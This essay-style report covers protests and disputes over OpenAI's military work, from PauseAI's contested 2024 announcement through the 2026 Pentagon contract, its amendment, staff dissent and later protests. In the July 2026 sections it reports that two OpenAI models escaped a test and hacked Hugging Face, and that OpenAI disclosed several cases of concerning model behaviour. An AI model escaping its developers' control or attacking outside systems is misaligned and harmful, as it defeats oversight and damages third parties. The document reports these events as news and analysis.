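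The test is also too demanding if applied strictly. Almost every dispute includes some facts that favour the other side, and even a fair announcement would lose a few people who later heard them. A commenter who does legal work suggested a better check in the discussion on *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*. Before publishing, the writer asks whether an opponent could reply with a true, non-misleading sentence that would leave reasonable readers feeling misled by the announcement. OpenAI could have replied that its known work for the Pentagon was on finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. The announcement therefore clearly fails this check, regardless of how many people would have gone home.

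Jason's practical worry was that readers who think both sides are spinning the facts usually do nothing, which helps whichever side has more power. PauseAI was far weaker than OpenAI and needed people to believe what it told them. Habryka's further objection was more to the choice of the small ask than to its accuracy. He had attended an earlier PauseAI protest but skipped this one, partly because he saw little reason to think that military work increases existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. He did not want organisers to count his presence at a protest about pausing AI as support for an unrelated demand. Entirely accurate publicity for the small ask would not remove this problem.

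### Misleading or deceptive?

Several commenters accepted that the text was misleading but objected to the word "deceptive" in the title of Samin's post, *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*. A statement can mislead because its writer was careless or too familiar with the subject to notice, but "deception requires a deceiver", as one of them wrote in response to the post. Jason said he had no opinion on whether the flyer was deceptive, because that would mean judging its author's state of mind.

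Samin's best reason for alleging deception was that he had warned Elmore in January. Elmore said she had found his criticisms confusing and thought he was mostly arguing that cybersecurity work was acceptable, a point her objection did not depend on. Samin replied that he had told her directly that the text left out crucial details. His published excerpts support him on that and make the omission harder to excuse, but they do not show that she understood the warning and kept the wording because it was useful. The rest of the exchange is private, so the accusation of deception remains unproven.

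He also argued that a community can be deceptive even if none of its members intends to deceive, when some of them know a message is misleading and nobody stops it. This idea fits the case poorly because, as Elmore pointed out, PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and did not need the movement's approval. The community had not written the announcement and had no authority to withdraw it. Another commenter, JWS, asked whether Samin wanted a central body to scan every press release. Samin answered that he would be content with a lighter check, such as having outsiders with a different background read the final text. That would probably have caught the problem, which Elmore's proofreaders missed because they knew too much.

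### OpenAI's later military work

When Samin's supporters objected that cybersecurity was hardly warfare, Elmore answered that it was "a foot in the door" for more involvement with the military. OpenAI's military involvement did grow, as she had said it might. By that October, Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) described the company as seeking out military uses it had forbidden a year earlier. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). This does not prove that the cybersecurity work led to the later deals, since other AI companies were also moving closer to the Pentagon.

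Later contracts do not make the announcement any more accurate. On all the public evidence, anyone who read it in February 2024 and concluded that OpenAI was then helping the Pentagon with combat was wrong. The later contracts also do not refute Samin, who was describing the work OpenAI had disclosed and did not predict that it would stop there.

PauseAI could have said openly that it was forecasting harm. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* thought the announcement was definitely misleading, but accepted that suicide prevention might be a first step towards propaganda or psychological warfare. In that case, the commenter wanted protesters to make clear that they were objecting because crossing this line could lead to harm, not because harm was already under way.

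## The 2026 protests over OpenAI's Pentagon contract

On the evening of Friday 27 February 2026, Altman announced that OpenAI's models would run on the Pentagon's classified network. A few hours earlier, the Trump administration had cut off Anthropic for insisting on two limits to military use, both of which OpenAI said it shared. OpenAI announced an amendment to its contract the following Monday, and about fifty people rallied outside its San Francisco headquarters the next day.

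### From small projects to classified networks

After dropping its ban on "military and warfare" uses, OpenAI gradually took on military work. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons company, to improve defences against drones. A month earlier, Fortune (2024) had reported that most of the American military's work with generative AI still consisted of small projects and tests. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an award of up to $200 million to OpenAI for AI prototypes. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on records the outlet obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the contract was signed in July and describes similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI.

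The four companies agreed to build tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and take part in simulated scenarios with its staff. In return, they could receive briefings on military operations and threats. In 2024, the Pentagon project OpenAI had disclosed was a competition to find flaws in open-source software. The official announcements of the 2025 contracts gave few details, so the people who protested in February 2026 could not have known how closely the companies had already agreed to work with the Pentagon.

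OpenAI stayed off the classified networks at first. In its explanation of the 2026 contract, it says it did not feel its safeguards were ready until then.

### Anthropic's refusal

The American military was already using Anthropic's Claude models widely, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refused and gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to loosen its terms, Mission Local (2026) reported. The Pentagon held that a private contractor cannot dictate how the government uses its tools for national security, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal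 for classified AI networks*.

Anthropic wanted more on surveillance than a promise to obey the law. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, cites a report in The Atlantic that Anthropic was particularly worried about commercially available data on Americans, such as their phone location records. Government agencies can buy this data, and its use is a legal grey area. An AI model could combine it into detailed profiles of very many people, which would otherwise require an impractical number of analysts. Anthropic's stated objection on weapons was less absolute. It said that current models were not reliable enough, so its position could change once they are.

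Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned the Pentagon down on Thursday, writing that the company could not "in good conscience accede". On Friday afternoon President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Minutes after the deadline, Hegseth called the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that Platformer says the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries.

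Altman had sounded like an ally of Anthropic during those two days, while also negotiating OpenAI's own contract with the Pentagon. He told his staff in a memo on Thursday that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines and that he would help to "de-escalate" the dispute, and on Friday he told CNBC that he mostly trusted Anthropic. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, noted that the deal came only hours after an all-staff meeting at OpenAI.

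Altman says he was trying to protect the industry. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic, and Altman publicly called the supply-chain label "a very bad decision". But Anthropic lost bargaining power once a competitor had agreed to take its place, whatever his intentions. River Bellamy, a software engineer who attended the Tuesday rally, told Platformer that OpenAI had been complicit in the Pentagon's attempt to crush Anthropic, and that "people have the right to say no to a contract".

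### From the announcement to the rally

The first protest that Friday supported Anthropic. Mission Local (2026) described chalk messages outside the company's office in the morning, including "Thank you for defending our freedoms" and "God loves Anthropic". Someone had washed them off by the afternoon.

That evening Altman posted that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles against mass domestic surveillance and for "human responsibility for the use of force". People then chalked a red line that seemed to go round the whole of OpenAI's headquarters building in Mission Bay. They also wrote "Show the contract", "History is watching" and "Don't help the government spy on Americans". Mission Local dates the chalking to Friday evening, soon after Altman's post, but Snappr News' *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* dates the first messages to Saturday evening.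 The best-known photographs, from Saturday 28 February, are compatible with both accounts.

On Saturday OpenAI published some passages of the contract, and that night Altman took questions from the public on X. He admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". He said OpenAI would "look like geniuses" if the deal calmed relations between the Pentagon and the industry, but if it didn't, people would keep calling the company rushed and careless. He was surprised that so many critics would rather have technology executives than elected officials decide how the government uses AI. He said he would be "terrified" of a world where AI companies acted as if they had more power than the government, and also of one where the government decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable.

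On Monday morning there were new chalk messages for OpenAI's staff, including "Where are your redlines?" and "You must speak up." That night Altman announced the amendment. KTVU's *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal* reported that he wrote that he should not have rushed to get the deal out on Friday and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

QuitGPT held its rally on Tuesday 3 March, from 4 to 6 p.m. Some people who planned to go had already heard about the amendment and did not think it was enough. Perrin Milliken, who works for a climate nonprofit, said that "actions always speak louder than words" (Farrell, 2026, *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco*). Platformer counted about three dozen people, Futurism about 50, and Snappr News between 50 and 75. Briefly's *I was at a QuitGPT protest* summarises a first-hand report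 that gave 40 to 50. People may have come and gone over the two hours, which could explain the different counts.

The protesters chanted "1, 2, 3, 4, we don't want a robot war!" and held signs reading "Sam Altman is watching you". Local News Matters (2026) reported that security guards kept them off OpenAI's property. Like the PauseAI protesters two years earlier, they appealed to OpenAI's employees, this time by chalking "Quit your job" on the pavement.

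The protesters were less united than their slogans made them seem. Platformer's reporter met people worried about surveillance, killer robots, data centres, unemployment and billionaires, and some were collecting signatures for a tax on billionaires. David Krueger, a computer science professor who thinks AI could cause human extinction, told the others that it "will kill everybody" and said he wanted to form a "broad anti-AI coalition". Most of the people the reporter spoke to used AI regularly, and several were loyal Anthropic customers. Some could discuss small details of the contract, while others had seen only a headline. A retired teacher pointed to a picture on a sign as an example of what he feared, not realising it was an AI-generated joke showing Altman and Hegseth with the Terminator.

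The contract brought these people together on one afternoon, but they had not agreed on a demand that OpenAI could meet. Some wanted stricter terms, which OpenAI might have been able to negotiate. Others had come about electricity prices, and no change to the contract would have satisfied them.

### What the amendment changed

OpenAI has published parts of the original contract and two clauses that it added on 2 March.

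| | Published 28 February | Added 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "all lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | Compliance with named laws; no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans |
| Data bought from companies | No mention | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with such data |
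| Intelligence agencies | Rules for "intelligence activities", with no agency excluded | Nothing in the published clauses, but OpenAI reports an assurance that agencies like the NSA will not use the system |
| Autonomous weapons | No use to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Nothing |

The amendment strengthens the contract's limits on surveillance. The earlier ban on "unconstrained" monitoring allowed monitoring under some constraint, and the new wording removes that gap. The clause on bought data addresses the use that had reportedly worried Anthropic most. While answering questions on Saturday, Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, had said that the company could not protect against an agency buying such data. The amendment does not stop these purchases, but it forbids the military from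 deliberately using OpenAI's system to track Americans with the data.

OpenAI's contract is weaker on weapons than its public red line, which is "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", without exceptions. The published passage of the contract bans this only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes many of those rules itself. Altman's phrase, human "responsibility", was also looser than the human "oversight" Anthropic had asked for. The Decoder pointed out that oversight means a person takes part before the weapon fires, whereas the military can assign responsibility afterwards.

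OpenAI's main answer is that its models run only in the cloud and not on "edge" devices, such as drones in the field. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is a good answer for a weapon that has to work without a connection, but it does not cover a model in a data centre that picks out targets for people or machines elsewhere. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Anthropic's models for "target identification" when they bombed Iran.

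### How lawyers read it

Mulligan made the strongest case for the contract. She said that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording but insisted that the contract include the existing laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that OpenAI's limits would hold even if those laws changed. She also argued that usage policies alone guarantee nothing. OpenAI runs its own "safety stack", which includes software that can block military requests that cross the company's limits, and its engineers with security clearance work alongside the users. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, added that a technology company will always depend to some extent on how the Pentagon interprets a contract. He was criticizing Anthropic for expecting too much from contract wording, but his point also applies to OpenAI's contract.

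Charles Bullock, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, agreed with part of Mulligan's argument. He thought the contract seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of existing surveillance law. But the Pentagon can change its policies on autonomous weapons whenever it wants, and he did not think the published wording obliged it to keep following the current ones. The text seems to support him, because it dates the directive on testing such weapons to January 2023 but gives no date for the "Department policy" on human control.

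Bullock was commenting before the amendment. Much of the later criticism concerned the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". American agencies that spy on foreigners also collect Americans' messages, which they call incidental collection and regard as legal. In 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told the Senate that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. A few months later, Edward Snowden's leaks showed that it routinely did. Under the new clause, the Pentagon could argue that any Americans caught in a search for foreigners were not its intended target.

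Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it "surveillance" for a model to compile dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. He also doubted that the contract excluded the NSA, because excluding it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work such as analysis for the war with Iran. Carson isn't neutral, since he co-founded a political fund that Anthropic partly finances, but his first doubt is consistent with the published clauses, which do not define "surveillance".

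Neither side could settle the matter, because OpenAI had published only extracts. Alan Rozenshtein, formerly a national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that the company could resolve the question only by releasing the contract. He saw two possibilities, both bad. Either OpenAI knew its limits were empty and wanted good publicity, or it and the Pentagon understood the same words differently. OpenAI has said that government rules prevent it from publishing a contract for a classified system. That may be true of the whole document, but OpenAI had already published the passages it wanted people to read. When someone on X asked for more, Mulligan replied that she was not "obligated to share contract language".

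### The staff letter and a resignation

Employees of Google and OpenAI began organising before OpenAI had a deal. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", called on the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing two of the Pentagon's demands. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the Pentagon wanted permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight".

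The letter grew quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on Friday 27 February, and Lee (2026), in Business Insider, put that day's split at 176 from Google and 47 from OpenAI. By Saturday there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to the blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Farrell reported more than 900 in all on the day of the rally, and Futurism nearly 1,000 soon afterwards. A week later, Fortune (2026) still wrote "nearly 900", so the final total is uncertain. The organisers checked that signatories worked at the companies but let them stay anonymous to the public, which makes signing less risky but also a weaker sign of commitment.

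This demand was much narrower than PauseAI's in 2024. PauseAI had wanted OpenAI to take no military clients, whereas the signatories accepted military work in general and objected to two uses of it. OpenAI said its contract ruled out both, so it could claim to have met the demand. Whether it had done so depends on the disputed wording, and some of its employees were not persuaded. Leo Gao, who works on keeping AI models aligned with human intentions, wrote that OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and then added "window dressing". On Monday morning, before the amendment, the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin posted that he didn't think the deal was "worth it". The post drew nearly 500,000 views, according to Fortune (2026).

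The amendment did not end the dissent. Gold reported in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that Jasmine Wang, who works on safety at OpenAI, wanted independent lawyers to examine the new wording. At a staff meeting on Tuesday, Altman repeated that rushing the deal had been a mistake, but said OpenAI could not weigh in on individual uses, such as which military operations were good or bad. Some employees were also annoyed that people were treating Anthropic as a hero despite its own years of work with the Pentagon.

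On Saturday 7 March, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the contract. Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) quoted her as writing that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that she described her resignation as a matter of "principle". She objected mainly to how OpenAI had made the decision, and expressed "deep respect" for Altman.

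Several headlines overstated her role by calling her OpenAI's head of robotics. OpenAI said in a statement appended to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) that she had managed hardware and operations within the robotics division, which someone else led. She was still the most senior person known to have left over the contract, and she left five days after the amendment that was supposed to settle the dispute. Other OpenAI employees and employees of Google filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon.

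### Why OpenAI amended the contract

The rally took place a day after the amendment, so it cannot have caused the change. OpenAI may have known that a protest was coming, but Platformer described it as spur-of-the-moment, and the prospect of a few dozen protesters is unlikely to have made the company renegotiate with the Pentagon. By Monday OpenAI was facing much more serious pressure from three other sources.

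Deletions of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose by 295 per cent in a single day, Snappr News reported, and one-star reviews rose by 775 per cent. Claude went from sixth place to first among free iPhone apps on Saturday. These figures show that people were angry, but they are a poor guide to revenue, because people can delete the app and keep a subscription, most users pay nothing, and the usual number of deletions is unknown. Anthropic said that its paid subscribers had more than doubled in 2026, though that count began in January, well before the dispute.

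Staff dissent probably worried Altman more. Dozens of his employees had signed the letter, some were publicly criticising him under their own names, and Kahn thought the weekend's publicity effort was partly aimed at them. Amodei went further in a leaked memo, claiming that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it "cared about placating employees". The memo is weak evidence, because Amodei was a rival writing on the day of the announcement, and he later apologised for its tone and called it out of date.

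Journalists and legal experts seem to have had the most influence on what the amendment contained. As soon as OpenAI published its extracts, they asked about data bought from companies, and Mulligan had no good answer. Two days later, the amendment included a clause covering that data. General anger from customers can explain why OpenAI acted quickly, but not why it closed that particular gap.

The critics had been just as vocal about autonomous weapons, but they won no concessions on that issue. One likely reason is that surveillance was easier for the Pentagon to concede. OpenAI says the Pentagon made clear during the talks that it already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If that is true, the Pentagon gave up little by agreeing to more explicit language. A firm ban on autonomous weapons would have restricted something the armed forces may want to do.

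### What the Pentagon had asked for

In September 2026, The Intercept published contract records it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. In an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely decline military users' instructions. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

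OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final contract includes the clause. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft and OpenAI rejected it. The denial warrants caution because The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer also first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. A few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that.

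The records therefore show what the Pentagon wanted, which OpenAI's explanation confirms, but they do not prove that OpenAI agreed to it. The request is still relevant to the dispute of February and March because OpenAI relied heavily on technical safeguards to defend its contract, and a model's ability to refuse is one of them. If the clause were in force, it would weaken the protection that OpenAI said made its contract better than Anthropic's. The two sides were already revising the contract three weeks before the announcement, so OpenAI had been preparing to expand its military work well before Anthropic's deadline, even if the last stage was as rushed as Altman said.

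The Intercept also received an amended contract dated 27 February, the day of the announcement. It allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. OpenAI had publicly presented its engineers' involvement as a safeguard. The contract describes their job as helping government staff set up and use the system, which is different from watching for abuse. A section headed "System Oversight" might give more detail, but the government blacked out all of it.

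### The contract since March

Protests over the contract continued for a few days after the rally. On 6 March, campaigners set up model killer robots in front of the Capitol in Washington. Platformer reported that week that OpenAI was back in talks with the Pentagon about further safeguards, but OpenAI's page about the agreement describes only one amendment, made on 2 March.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with a group of technology companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on its classified networks. DW counted seven companies, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, while The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* also listed Oracle. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some of the companies had active contracts and others had only agreed to sign one. Boycotting only OpenAI made less sense after that, since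 many of its competitors were also selling to the Pentagon, on what The Decoder presumed were the same terms.

In August a federal judge overturned the supply-chain label that Hegseth had put on Anthropic. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work at the end of that month, after months of security tests. In September Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement still reflected OpenAI's three red lines and that the company would continue to work closely with the Pentagon. The classified work grew out of a two-year contract from 2025, which would run until the summer of 2027.

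## Protests at OpenAI from July 2026

Several of the groups that protested at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 had started with other targets, such as oil companies or Elon Musk. They objected to AI data centres and to OpenAI's military work and lobbying. One protest was themed on an accident that July. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

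### Body bags in San Francisco

On the morning of Thursday 16 July, OpenAI employees found empty body bags outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. A banner beside them listed the names of children who died when an American bomb hit a school in Iran. *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that two groups, Tesla Takedown and Stop the Money Pipeline, had apparently put them there to protest against OpenAI's work for the Pentagon. The groups planned similar displays at Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Tesla. OpenAI did not say that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack until the following Tuesday, so this protest had nothing to do with that accident.

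The two groups had previously campaigned together against Musk and DOGE, his cost-cutting programme in the federal government. Stop The Money Pipeline says that during that campaign a county pension board in Pennsylvania paused some of its investments in Tesla, and the city of Davis, California, blocked contracts with Musk's companies. Stop The Money Pipeline also urged T-Mobile to drop a contract with Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. Each of these demands concerned a particular investment or contract that the recipient could act on. The demand at OpenAI was vaguer. Business Today's *Anti AI protest reaches OpenAI HQ* describes general opposition to the company's partnership with the Defense Department and to AI in warfare, but mentions no contract term that the groups wanted OpenAI to change.

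OpenAI worked for the Pentagon, but the banner suggested a closer link to the deaths in Iran than the public evidence supported. Neither report says OpenAI's models were involved in bombing the school. Dellinger mentions only Anthropic's model, which the military had reportedly used to identify targets in its first strikes on Iran. Senators were still pressing the Pentagon to release its findings about the school. The names made sense as part of an objection to all technology companies that work with the armed forces, but someone walking past OpenAI's office could easily have concluded that its software had helped to kill those children. PauseAI's 2024 announcement had a similar problem.

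Much of the coverage was about the safety of technology executives. Dellinger stressed that the bags were not a threat, but began with a Wall Street Journal report that executives feared for their lives. Business Today mentioned two attacks on Altman's home and a security company's estimate that threats against AI executives, companies and data centres had risen sevenfold between late February and May. The display got the organisers attention, but the coverage also presented OpenAI's leaders as potential victims. Neither outlet gave a number of participants, reported any arrests or included a response from OpenAI.

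### The occupation of the Washington office

On Monday 10 August, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the building near the White House where OpenAI has its lobbying office. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs reading "OpenAI Bought My Senator". The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, organised the protest with QuitGPT, the boycott campaign that had rallied over the Pentagon contract in March. After two hours the police arrested 13 people for unlawful entry, according to the police report that Wilkins obtained.

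The students mainly protested against OpenAI's political influence. Common Dreams' *Stop Stealing Our Future* (2026), a sympathetic article from a progressive news site, says OpenAI had pushed to stop states from writing their own AI rules and had sought legal immunity even when AI contributes to mass killing. It also says Leading the Future, a political committee that supports the AI industry, was expected to spend $200 million on the midterm elections. Sunrise's executive director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, called such spending "legalized bribes".

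This evidence doesn't fully support the claim "OpenAI Bought My Senator". The article doesn't identify a senator who changed position for money, and the only donation it connects with OpenAI by name is the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Brockman, gave to MAGA Inc. Common Dreams suggests that OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon contract was a reward for that donation, but this inference is weak because the Pentagon gave similar contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The students' complaint about lobbying is stronger because it concerns positions that OpenAI itself took and could drop.

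They did not, however, focus on asking OpenAI to drop them. The occupation was part of a month of protests in more than 20 states that called on elected officials to "Dump Big Tech". Politicians were a sensible audience because Congress was in recess and the midterms were less than three months away. But since the main demand was addressed to officials, OpenAI could not have met it. Raya Gupta, a student organiser, said her generation had no guarantee of jobs after college, clean drinking water or a say in politics. Neither Wilkins nor Common Dreams reported a reply from OpenAI.

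### "Rogue Day" in Bellevue

Four days later, the campaign reached OpenAI's office in Bellevue. The office had opened in March with about 250 employees in the region and room to grow to 1,400. Some protesters went into the lobby dressed as rogue AI agents and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI", a reference to the Hugging Face attack. GeekWire reported that the protesters said they were concerned about data centres, energy use and a race between AI companies that they considered out of control. QuitGPT organised the protest with four other groups: the Oil & Gas Action Network, Troublemakers Community, Washington AI Resistance and the Salish Sea Action Collective.

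GeekWire gave no attendance figure and mentioned no arrests. It asked OpenAI for comment but reported no response. The New York Post called the protest "cringeworthy", which GeekWire counted as a success for the organisers because a national newspaper had noticed them. The success was limited, since readers could easily have remembered the pink vests rather than the complaint about data centres.

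The organisers based their costumes and song on the accident, but they would probably have made the same demands without it. Stopping a data centre might slow AI development a little and would matter to people who live nearby, but it would do little to stop a model from escaping during a test.

### Protesting against an accident

People who protest against a company's decision can usually ask the company to reverse it. OpenAI could restore the clause it had deleted from its usage policy, and it could try to renegotiate or end its contract with the Pentagon. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody there decided to attack Hugging Face, and the attack could not be undone. OpenAI didn't defend it either. Protesters therefore had to work out for themselves what the company should do differently, and equally alarmed people could reasonably disagree. Some might want safer tests, while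 others might want a new law or a halt to development.

Accidents often result from decisions. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023 after supporting Altman's removal, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI companies were "moving so fast that they are not taking the time to do things well". She thought this explained both recent cases of AI systems escaping their developers' control. If she is right, protesters had good reason to object to OpenAI's pace. But a company's pace depends on many choices about deadlines, staff and testing, most of which outsiders never hear about. Asking a company to slow down is also close to the general demand for a pause that some protesters had been making for years.

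A promise in OpenAI's safety policy would have fitted the accident much better. According to Platformer, the policy says that if OpenAI develops a model with "critical" capabilities, it will "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Platformer thought the Hugging Face attack seemed to match the policy's description of such a model. OpenAI did not respond when Platformer asked whether the promise applied, though it told Fortune that it was conducting a "thorough review" and would publish a technical report. OpenAI might have had a good defence, because the policy refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and breaking into one company does not obviously prove that a model can break into many such systems.

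Even so, the protesters could have asked OpenAI to say publicly whether its model had reached the critical level and, if it had, to keep its promise to stop. This would have been a small request, based on OpenAI's own policy, that the company could grant on its own. GeekWire does not report anyone in Bellevue making it. The promise may have been too technical for a protest whose organisers mostly cared about other things.

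A march on 17 September followed more worrying news about OpenAI's models. The company had disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported that dozens of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices and then to City Hall. The demands were again general. Stop the AI Race, which organised the march, wanted a pause in the development of more powerful systems until stronger safeguards and international rules were in place, and a global treaty to limit what those systems can do. The marchers also asked San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency. The city could have declared one, but it would have been mostly symbolic because a city has little power over how companies train their models.

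The same group had made a more precise demand on 11 July, before the Hugging Face accident became public. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reports that hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) gives the full demand: the chief executive of every major AI laboratory must publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. Sloan wrote that he came because he admired this demand, and that he would not have joined a march against AI in general.

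The conditional commitment partly solves the problem of asking one company to stop while its competitors carry on. Altman could make it alone and would only have to act on it once the others had agreed. The marchers had no broken promise to point to, so they asked for a new one that they could later hold companies to. The word "credibly" is the weak point, because a reluctant company could always say it did not believe a competitor, particularly one in another country.

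### Killer robots at the developers' conference

Protesters raised the issue of military work again at the end of September, outside OpenAI's annual developers' conference, DevDay, which the company held at a former military base in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times reported that dozens of people took part, some in killer robot costumes. They chanted "Sam Altman, get off it. Put people over profit" and carried signs including "Where is your moral codex?", apparently a pun on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Matt Nichols of Berkeley, who was dressed as a robot, objected to the use of AI to move people towards "a surveillance state with no accountability".

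Another sign read "No Killer Robots for ICE", referring to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ICE was a new target, and the limits OpenAI had negotiated in its Pentagon contract would not cover it because it belongs to a different department. The newspaper did not mention a specific contract between OpenAI and ICE, so its account does not make clear what the protesters wanted the company to cancel. It also did not name the organisers or report any arrests or any reply to the protesters. On stage, Altman said that AI should give people "more power over their own lives", while the protesters outside feared, more or less, that it would take that power away.

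### Broader coalitions and fewer quotations

By autumn, PauseAI and other groups worried about human extinction were only part of the opposition to OpenAI. Climate campaigners helped organise the body-bag display and the protests in Washington and Bellevue. The Young Democratic Socialists of America joined Sunrise and QuitGPT in training students before the Washington occupation. Irreplaceable, which launched in August, brought in leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions.

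This variety did not draw especially large crowds. The march on 11 July, which had a single demand, drew hundreds of people, while the Washington occupation drew a little over 30 and the protest at DevDay drew dozens. The comparison is rough, because the march took place on a Saturday and an occupation that risks arrest needs few people. But it suggests that adding causes does not reliably increase turnout.

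None of the slogans or demands that journalists reported from the body-bag display, Washington, Bellevue or DevDay quoted a promise by OpenAI. OpenAI's usage policy and its limits on military work would have been little help to people worried about a data centre's water and electricity use, because they cover what people may do with its models. Sunrise's objection to lobbying did not depend on a broken promise either.

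The DevDay protesters had less reason to ignore OpenAI's own statements. They demanded an end to AI surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, so they could have asked OpenAI to bring its Pentagon contract into line with its stricter public red line on weapons. But some of them wanted OpenAI to keep AI away from the military altogether, and they may have been wise not to quote a standard that would still let OpenAI work for the Pentagon.

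### October and November

The rallies at OpenAI in October and November did not target a particular decision. About two dozen people came on 20 October as part of Irreplaceable's walkout in 50 cities, and KQED reported signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Stop the AI Race called for a treaty at its 14 November rally, which it timed to fall just before a meeting between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, and it announced other rallies in about 20 cities worldwide, according to enikos.gr.

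Protesters did respond to a specific corporate decision on 19 November, but at Anthropic, which was listing its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Their demands were not about the listing. Africanews' *US* (2026) describes signs reading "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who spoke at the protest, told KTVU that the companies were planning to automate the whole process of developing new AI. The listing let the organisers protest when journalists would already be writing about Anthropic, much as the Pentagon story had given PauseAI a news peg in 2024.

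OpenAI may face something similar, since it has reportedly postponed its own listing until 2027, but the next protest may come sooner. Elliot Callender, who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in November, told reporters he intended to protest at OpenAI afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reported that he wanted Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement, spend all its money on lobbying for a treaty between two countries, and warn its users about its product. Anthropic could easily issue a warning, but it could hardly stay in business if it spent all its money on lobbying.

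## Google employees against Project Maven and Project Nimbus

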